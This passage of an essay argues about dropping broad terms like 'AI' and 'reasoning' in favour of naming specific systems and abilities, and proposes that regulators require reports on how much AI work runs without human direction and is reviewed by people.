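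The third option is to drop the broad term. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recommend this for "AI" itself, using military systems as their example. The same label covers facial recognition, software that drafts briefings and weapons that operate without a human controller. Because an objection to one may not apply to the others, Wood and colleagues want critics and regulators to name the system they mean. Zan and colleagues give similar advice about abilities. They tell users with a new need to run a new test instead of guessing from what a person with similar skills could do.

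Narrower words reduce ambiguity but don't always remove it. "Common-sense reasoning" is narrower than "reasoning", yet it still covered two abilities that were almost unrelated in small models. A list of narrow abilities can also miss a dangerous one that nobody thought to include, whereas a broad word at least gives a regulator grounds to ask about it.

The bookkeeper can drop "reasoning" and ask about invoices. A regulator who worries about recursive self-improvement needs a broader question, but she doesn't need a complete definition of "AI research". She could require every company to report how much work AI completes without human direction, how much of that work a person reviews, and how fast progress is compared with a fixed year. Anthropic has already urged other developers to publish figures like its own using a public method, so that people can compare them over time and perhaps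 between companies. The method would have to define a piece of work, or one company could count code changes while another counted whole projects.
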